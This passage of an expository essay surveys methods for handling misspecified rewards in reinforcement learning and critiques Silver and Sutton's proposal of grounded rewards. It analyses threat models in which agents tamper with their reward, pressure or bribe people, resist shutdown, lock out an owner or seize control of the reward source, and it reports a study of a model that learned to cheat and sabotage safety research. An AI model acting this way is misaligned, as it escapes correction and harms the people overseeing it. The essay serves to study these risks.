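Here μ is the share of time a policy spends on each situation and action, with later time discounted, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's shares differ from the reference policy's, and it grows quickly when the new policy often does what the reference policy rarely did. If a delivery robot used to take a garden path on 10 percent of its trips and now takes it on half, the square root of χ² is about 1.3. If it used to take the path on only 1 percent, the root is about 4.9, and if it never took the path, the penalty is infinite. The penalty disappears when r = 1, because the proxy can then be trusted completely wherever the reference policy goes.

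This method requires a reference policy that is already acceptable. Marklund and colleagues point out that doing worse than a very good reference policy may do no harm. The penalty also discourages new improvements, because it treats an excellent route that nobody has tried the same as a route through the flower beds.

### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption but consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. For each policy, they find the reward function in this set that gives the lowest return, and they train the agent to maximize that lowest return.

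They prove that if the true reward belongs to the set, and the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never did, then its true reward exceeds that of the reference policy by at least

$$r\,p-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}$$

where p is the new policy's average proxy reward. Both rewards are on a scale where the reference policy has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first term is the part of the proxy gain that the correlation guarantees. The second is a penalty for changes in behaviour beyond those needed to raise the proxy. Here are two made-up policies:

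| | Cautious policy | Bold policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward p | 1 | 2 |
| Divergence χ² | 2 | 20 |
| Guaranteed change if r = 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Guaranteed change if r = 0.6 | −0.2 | −2.0 |

The bold policy has twice the proxy reward of the cautious one, but only the cautious policy is sure to be an improvement, and only if the correlation is 0.8. A negative number describes the worst reward in the set, so the policy won't necessarily do harm.

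Liu and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, including simulated traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control. They report better worst-case returns than with the penalty from *Correlated Proxies*, and competitive true reward. The improvement is partly to be expected, because the new method trains for worst-case returns. In a fairer test, they drew 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several levels of correlation for the traffic and pandemic tasks. The new method had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of these levels.

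The designer still has to choose the correlation r, and nobody has a principled way to do it. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r for each task and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar. If the actual correlation is lower than the chosen value, the guarantee may not hold.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which makes it easier to see which weights would do the most damage. In the pandemic task, the proxy included infections, the level of restrictions and abrupt policy changes. The true reward also included political cost, weighted the same as infections. When Liu and colleagues tested the trained policies on features left out of training, this version lost some of its advantage, while the general version was barely affected.

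Neither version offers protection in situations the reference policy never reached, because the correlation puts no limit on the true reward there. In theory the agent should avoid these situations completely, but some trained policies still entered them. Liu and colleagues left the episodes where this happened out of the worst-case figures and separately reported how much time each policy spent in such situations.

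### Treating the reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the proxy as evidence of what the designer wants. The agent infers which intended rewards would have led a sensible designer to choose this proxy for the environment she had in mind.

Suppose an engineer designs the reward for a mining machine in a dry valley and never mentions rivers. When the machine moves to a valley with a river, it treats the omission as an oversight rather than a sign that rivers don't matter to her. Driving through the water might be worth −10, 0 or +10 to her, and the dry valley provides no evidence about which. A shortcut through the river saves 2 points of fuel. If the machine maximizes the average over the three possibilities, it takes the shortcut, because the average value of driving through water is 0. To go around, it must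 also give extra weight to bad outcomes. The method assumes that the proxy worked well in the dry valley and that the engineer's real goal is among the possibilities the machine evaluates.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) has the agent give less weight to a reward when its own value estimates disagree or when the people who rated the action disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer reward-hacking incidents than with other methods in small grid worlds, where programs simulated the human raters. The method depends on the proxy's error being small wherever there is little disagreement, so it would not help with a wrong answer that all the raters prefer.

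## Would rewards measured in the world solve the problem?

If every rater prefers a wrong answer, a designer could stop asking raters and instead measure what happens when someone acts on the answer. Silver and Sutton (2025) want to build AI this way in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future agents to learn mainly by acting over months or years, with rewards based on the consequences of their actions. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, which learned from the consequences of its moves, but only in board games.

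### Judging a plan or its result

Chatbots learn largely from what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, in which an expert judges a piece of health advice or a suggested experiment before anyone has tried it. They argue that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that its raters underrate. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, for example, AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo played a move that some commentators took for a mistake. A rater might have marked the move down, but AlphaGo's training had rewarded winning, and it won the game.

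Silver and Sutton's more recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs, so no rater had to find its arguments elegant or familiar.

People can often recognize a good solution that they could never have found, so a system trained on human ratings can become better than its raters at finding solutions. The limits of human ratings matter most where a better answer looks worse until someone tries it.

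Silver and Sutton call a reward "grounded" if it measures consequences. A person can still provide such a reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty, but an expert's approval of the recipe is not grounded. Their list of possible signals includes profit, sales, exam results, energy consumption, carbon dioxide levels, resting heart rate, hunger, pain and likes.

Several rewards measured in the world have already caused trouble. Likes are real events, but they depend partly on a post's position in the feed. Star ratings in the online labour market were also grounded, but employers inflated them out of kindness. Grounding a reward prevents the mistakes people make when they guess at consequences, but the signal may still be a poor measure of what people want.

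### Heart rate, sleep and steps

Silver and Sutton admit that an agent with one fixed signal would make a poor general assistant, because users want different things. They sketch a scheme with two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximizes a reward that a neural network computes from signals in the world. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied she is, and her feedback adjusts which signals the network uses and how it combines them. If she asks for help with Spanish, the reward might be her exam results. If she wants to get fitter, it might be some function of her heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent could then learn a lot with only a little feedback from her, since it can count her steps all day without asking her anything.

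Suppose the network starts with this formula for fitness:

$$\text{reward}=\text{thousands of steps}+\text{hours of sleep}-\tfrac12(\text{resting heart rate}-50)$$

| The user's day | Steps | Sleep (hours) | Resting heart rate | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 5,000 | 7 | 70 | 2 | −2.75 |
| Swimming and weights | 4,000 | 7.5 | 64 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
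| Long walks on an injured foot | 16,000 | 7 | 68 | 14 | −1.2 |
| Pills that slow the heart | 5,000 | 7 | 55 | 9.5 | 4.75 |
| Tracker attached to a paint shaker | 40,000 | 7 | 70 | 37 | −1 |

The paint shaker example comes from *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), an AI safety researcher's critique of the proposal. At first, the shaker earns by far the highest reward. The swimmer is getting fitter, but because she leaves her tracker in the locker, she scores below everything except doing nothing. The formula leaves out strength, flexibility, diet, pain and whether she enjoys the exercise.

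Suppose she complains about her foot and the paint shaker, and the network cuts the weight of steps to a twentieth. Swimming then ranks above both, but the pills now rank first. Her feedback corrects only the errors she notices, and she may not complain about the pills because nothing hurts.

Silver and Sutton see this kind of correction as a safety benefit. A system making too many paperclips could change its reward when people showed concern, before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when someone games the system. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that agents acting on their own for long periods increase some risks, since people have fewer chances to intervene.

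### Can people keep correcting the reward?

Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience, but he expects the scheme to fail once an agent plans well enough. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent can raise the reward by pressuring her to give good feedback. If she wants to learn Spanish over five years and an exam measures her progress, the agent can bribe whoever runs the exam. If she wants to be fit, the agent can force her to exercise and prevent her from switching it off.

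He argues that adjusting the weights wouldn't help if every possible setting rewards something dangerous. Whether every setting does depends on what the agent can do. If the fitness assistant can only suggest kinds of exercise, some weights in the example work quite well. If it can also obtain pills, move the tracker or threaten the user, weights that work well are much harder to find.

Rewarding the agent only for results within the next hour would give it less reason to seek control over people. But Byrnes points out that the agent would then lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

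Developers currently handle bad rewards with what Byrnes calls the usual debugging loop. They train an agent, and if they dislike what it does, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. This would be enough to stop the racing boat from circling in its lagoon. Byrnes expects the loop to keep working for a while and then fail disastrously, because a good planner will treat being switched off as an obstacle to plan around, much as someone who thinks the cafeteria might be closed packs a lunch. Developers would see nothing to fix in an agent that expects correction and behaves well until nobody can correct it.

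A commenter on the post suggested that this danger might limit itself. If agents cheated so much that their work was useless, companies would have to solve the problem before they could build very capable ones, and the solution might also make the agents safe. Byrnes replied that ordinary debugging would be enough to keep products useful. He thought companies would correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model "in the very near future" without any new ideas. That prediction now looks too optimistic, given how much GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests. But OpenAI still built the newer model, which fits his larger point that unsolved cheating needn't stop companies from making progress.

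Byrnes also described a reward that needs no formula. A person holds a button and presses it only when she is sure she won't regret it, for example after the agent has earned her a billion dollars and she has checked her bank account. The commenter objected that waiting for people's verdicts would throw away most of the value of automation. Byrnes answered that people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. He thought the button would work until the agent could seize it.

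He doesn't think the button would work for research on AI safety, because people can't reliably check the results. The agent would learn to produce arguments that convince the person with the button, whether or not the arguments are correct. The commenter thought checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. Their disagreement matters because many people hope to use AI to do this research.

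In an April 2025 DeepMind podcast quoted by Byrnes, Silver said that he didn't want to claim to have the answers on safety and that getting it right would take an enormous amount of research. He has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence (Fortune, 2026). In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he says that training agents in simulations will help because researchers can see how an agent behaves toward others, including less intelligent ones.

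Sutton has also founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator. If so, an agent's good behaviour in a simulation is limited evidence of how it will behave in the world, and weaker evidence still if the agent can tell the two apart.

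### Between the gold and the number

Even a perfectly chosen signal has to be produced by a physical process, and the machine could interfere with that process. The mining machine's reward depends on a scale that weighs the gold, a program that reads the scale and perhaps a clerk who enters the weight. The machine could lean on the scale, edit the program or bribe the clerk, all of which are reward tampering. The racing boat didn't tamper with its reward, since it collected its points by the game's own rules.

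Sutton and Barto require the source of the reward to be out of the agent's reach. This is easy to arrange for a chess program, because none of its moves can change how the game is scored. The commenter in Byrnes's discussion similarly said that AlphaZero and other successes of reinforcement learning came mostly from games that were easy to protect. A machine with arms, or an agent that can edit files, may be able to reach the source of its own reward.

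In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what ideal agents would do with a "delusion box", an imagined device between the agent and the world that lets the agent change its own observations in any way it chooses. These agents have unlimited computing power and consider every explanation of their observations that a computer program could express.

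| What the agent is built to seek | What the box gives it |
|---|---|
| Reward | The highest reward at every step |
| A goal, which it judges by its observations | Observations in which it has reached the goal |
| Correct predictions of its observations | Observations that are easy to predict |
| Knowledge of the world | Nothing useful, since the box hides the world |

Ring and Orseau conclude that only the knowledge-seeking agent would leave the box alone. The reward-seeking agent would use it, and could then lose reward only if something damaged its code, so it would behave much like an agent whose only goal was to survive. Real agents have limited computing power and may never discover such a box, so this result about perfect reward-seekers doesn't predict what today's programs will do.

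### Removing the reason to tamper

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues looked for designs that give an agent no incentive to tamper with its reward. They drew each design as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If the arrows lead from the agent's action to the reward program, and from there to the total reward the agent maximizes, the agent may gain by changing the program.

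Suppose the mining machine gets a reward of 1 per kilogram of gold and can dig 5 kg a day for ten days, for a total of 50. It could instead spend the first day rewriting its reward program to give it 1,000 on each of the other nine days for standing still, for a total of 9,000. An ordinary reward maximizer would rewrite the program. One proposal by Everitt and colleagues is that the agent evaluate every plan using its current reward program. That program gives standing still a reward of 0 because it produces no gold, so the machine digs.

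This creates a new difficulty if the owner wants to change the program. Suppose she plans to reward clean water instead of gold from the third day. A machine that foresees the change expects to dig for only two days and get 10 kg of gold. If it can lock her out by giving up one day's work, it can dig for nine days and get 45 kg, so locking her out scores higher under its current program.

Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that plans as if its program will never change. It expects to dig for all ten days whatever the owner does, so it has no reason to waste a day on the lock. It also has no reason to rewrite the program. Silver and Sutton's scheme would need something like this, because it relies on users being able to change the reward.

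Neither design solves the problem of the scale. If the current program rewards the weight on the scale, a boulder is still worth as much as the same weight of gold. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of directly on its observations. The designer then has to find the agent's belief about gold among everything else it has learned, and that belief has to be accurate.

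### The number on the box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with its reward, with catastrophic results. They assume the designer has a magic box that displays how good the state of the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

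Based on everything the agent sees in training, its reward could be either the number on the box or whatever number the camera reads. The agent can find out which by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If it gets a reward of 1, the reward is whatever the camera reads, and it no longer depends on the state of the world.

Cohen and colleagues think the agent would go on to protect the camera from anything that might ever interfere with it, including people who want their box back. It could always use a little more energy to make its reward slightly more certain, and people need energy too, for example to grow food.

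The argument makes six assumptions. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do. It understands the benefits and drawbacks of experiments and acts on that understanding. It has no strong built-in bias toward the explanation its designers had in mind. It would lose little by running the test with the paper, whichever explanation is correct. An agent with enough possible actions probably has some way to take control of the reward. Finally, a sufficiently advanced agent can beat people in a contest for that control, if winning is possible.

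The assumption about bias is one of the easier ones to doubt, since nobody knows which explanation a large neural network would favour. But the agent only needs to take the camera explanation seriously enough to run a test that gives up little reward, even if it favours another explanation. Cohen and colleagues mention some designs that might avoid the problem, such as agents that imitate people and agents that plan only a short way ahead in a sealed room.

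### Do agents come to want reward?

Cohen and colleagues' agent tampers because it chooses actions for the reward it expects. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training on reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent like that. In the methods he has in mind, an agent acts, a reward arrives, and the training program strengthens whatever in the network led to the action, even if the agent never thought about reward.

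Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward whenever it puts litter in a bin. Training strengthens its tendency to notice litter, pick it up and look for a bin. If the robot ends up wanting anything, it may want clean floors. It could learn that editing its reward program would produce a huge reward, yet still have no interest in doing so, just as many people know that heroin feels good and refuse to try it.

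Training also can't strengthen an action that the robot never tries. If the robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of editing the program on each attempt, the chance that it ever does so in a million attempts is about 0.1 percent. The rats that kept pressing a lever for electric current had all felt the current first. This protection is weaker for an agent that can reason, because it might edit the program out of curiosity or as part of another plan, and training would then strengthen that behavior.

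Turner's argument applies most directly to methods that use reward to strengthen actions the agent has already taken. It applies less well to an agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction, which is closer to the agent Cohen and colleagues assume. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents should use a world model to predict the effects of their actions, including the reward. Their proposal may therefore lead toward this second kind of agent, for which Turner's argument is least reassuring.

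Byrnes adds that agents of this kind usually judge plans by a learned estimate of their value, which can differ from the reward, especially for plans unlike anything the agent has tried. He compares this with people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Some alcoholics even take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, so they change their own rewards to fit what they value. This is good for the alcoholic, but an agent that doesn't want reward may also change its reward program to protect some value its designer never intended, which would alarm her.

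*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study published by Anthropic in November 2025, provides some evidence about what agents do learn from a faulty reward. The researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned the reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave worse in unrelated situations, for instance by cooperating with malicious requests and trying to sabotage safety research. Standard training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked on longer tasks by itself.

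When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward was the same in both cases, so what the model learned depended on more than the reward. This supports Turner's view that reward shapes an agent without simply becoming its goal. The wider misbehaviour also shows that training can produce something worse than a tendency to seek high scores. The researchers had taught the model about the cheats and chosen tasks that allowed them, so the study doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

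### From objectives to a reward function

Designers still have to choose rewards for today's agents, and many do it by trial and error. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) offers a more orderly procedure for people who aren't experts in reinforcement learning. The designer starts by describing the task in plain language, then asks why each objective matters until the answers reach something basic. For a car journey, she might want to avoid traffic to save time, avoid tolls to save money, and drive smoothly to keep the passengers comfortable.

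She then finds something measurable for each basic objective, such as the trip's length in seconds, its cost in dollars or the passengers' reported satisfaction. This step can easily go wrong. For avoiding collisions, Shi and Knox suggest measuring the vehicle's peak acceleration, or how abruptly its acceleration changes. But a heavy lorry hardly slows down when it hits a cyclist, so the collision produces a small reading, while the hard braking that would have saved him produces a large one.

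The list of measurements is usually too long, so the designer next shortens it by drawing a diagram of which quantities cause which. She can leave out a quantity if the reward accounts for all its direct causes. Suppose tolls and fuel together determine the cost of a trip, and each takes one hour to measure, while the total cost takes three. She should measure tolls and fuel. If tolls took three hours, she should measure the total cost instead. A standard algorithm can find the set that takes the least work to measure, even for a large diagram.

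This approach depends on a complete causal diagram. If the car also incurs parking fees but the diagram omits them, an agent rewarded for low tolls and fuel use may choose an expensive car park. Rewarding causes instead of the result also brings back some of the risk of rewarding intermediate steps, as when a chess program is rewarded for capturing pieces.

Finally, the designer needs weights, because the reward is a weighted sum. The program has her choose between invented trips. If she would pay $10 to save 20 minutes but not $20, a minute is worth between 50 cents and a dollar to her. If she would also pay $15, it is worth at least 75 cents. Each answer removes a large part of the remaining range. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of quantities, and greater precision adds only a few more.

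Every new question concerns only weights that fit all the previous answers, so the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that the program can't detect a mistake. If she carelessly refuses the $15 trip, the program narrows its search to between 50 and 75 cents a minute, and no later question can take the search back above 75. A weighted sum also can't select some compromises, like the one between gold and water in the valley, unless someone builds the compromise into the quantities. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether people would design better rewards this way than by trial and error.

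Shi and Knox advise adding other measurements when an agent might game one, chosen so that the agent can do well on all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wants. The fitness assistant could include a timed run and a monthly strength test. A paint shaker wouldn't help with the run, and some pills that slow the heart make running harder, so both tricks would earn less reward than they did in the table. But if all the results pass through one app, the extra tests don't protect against an agent that can edit the app.
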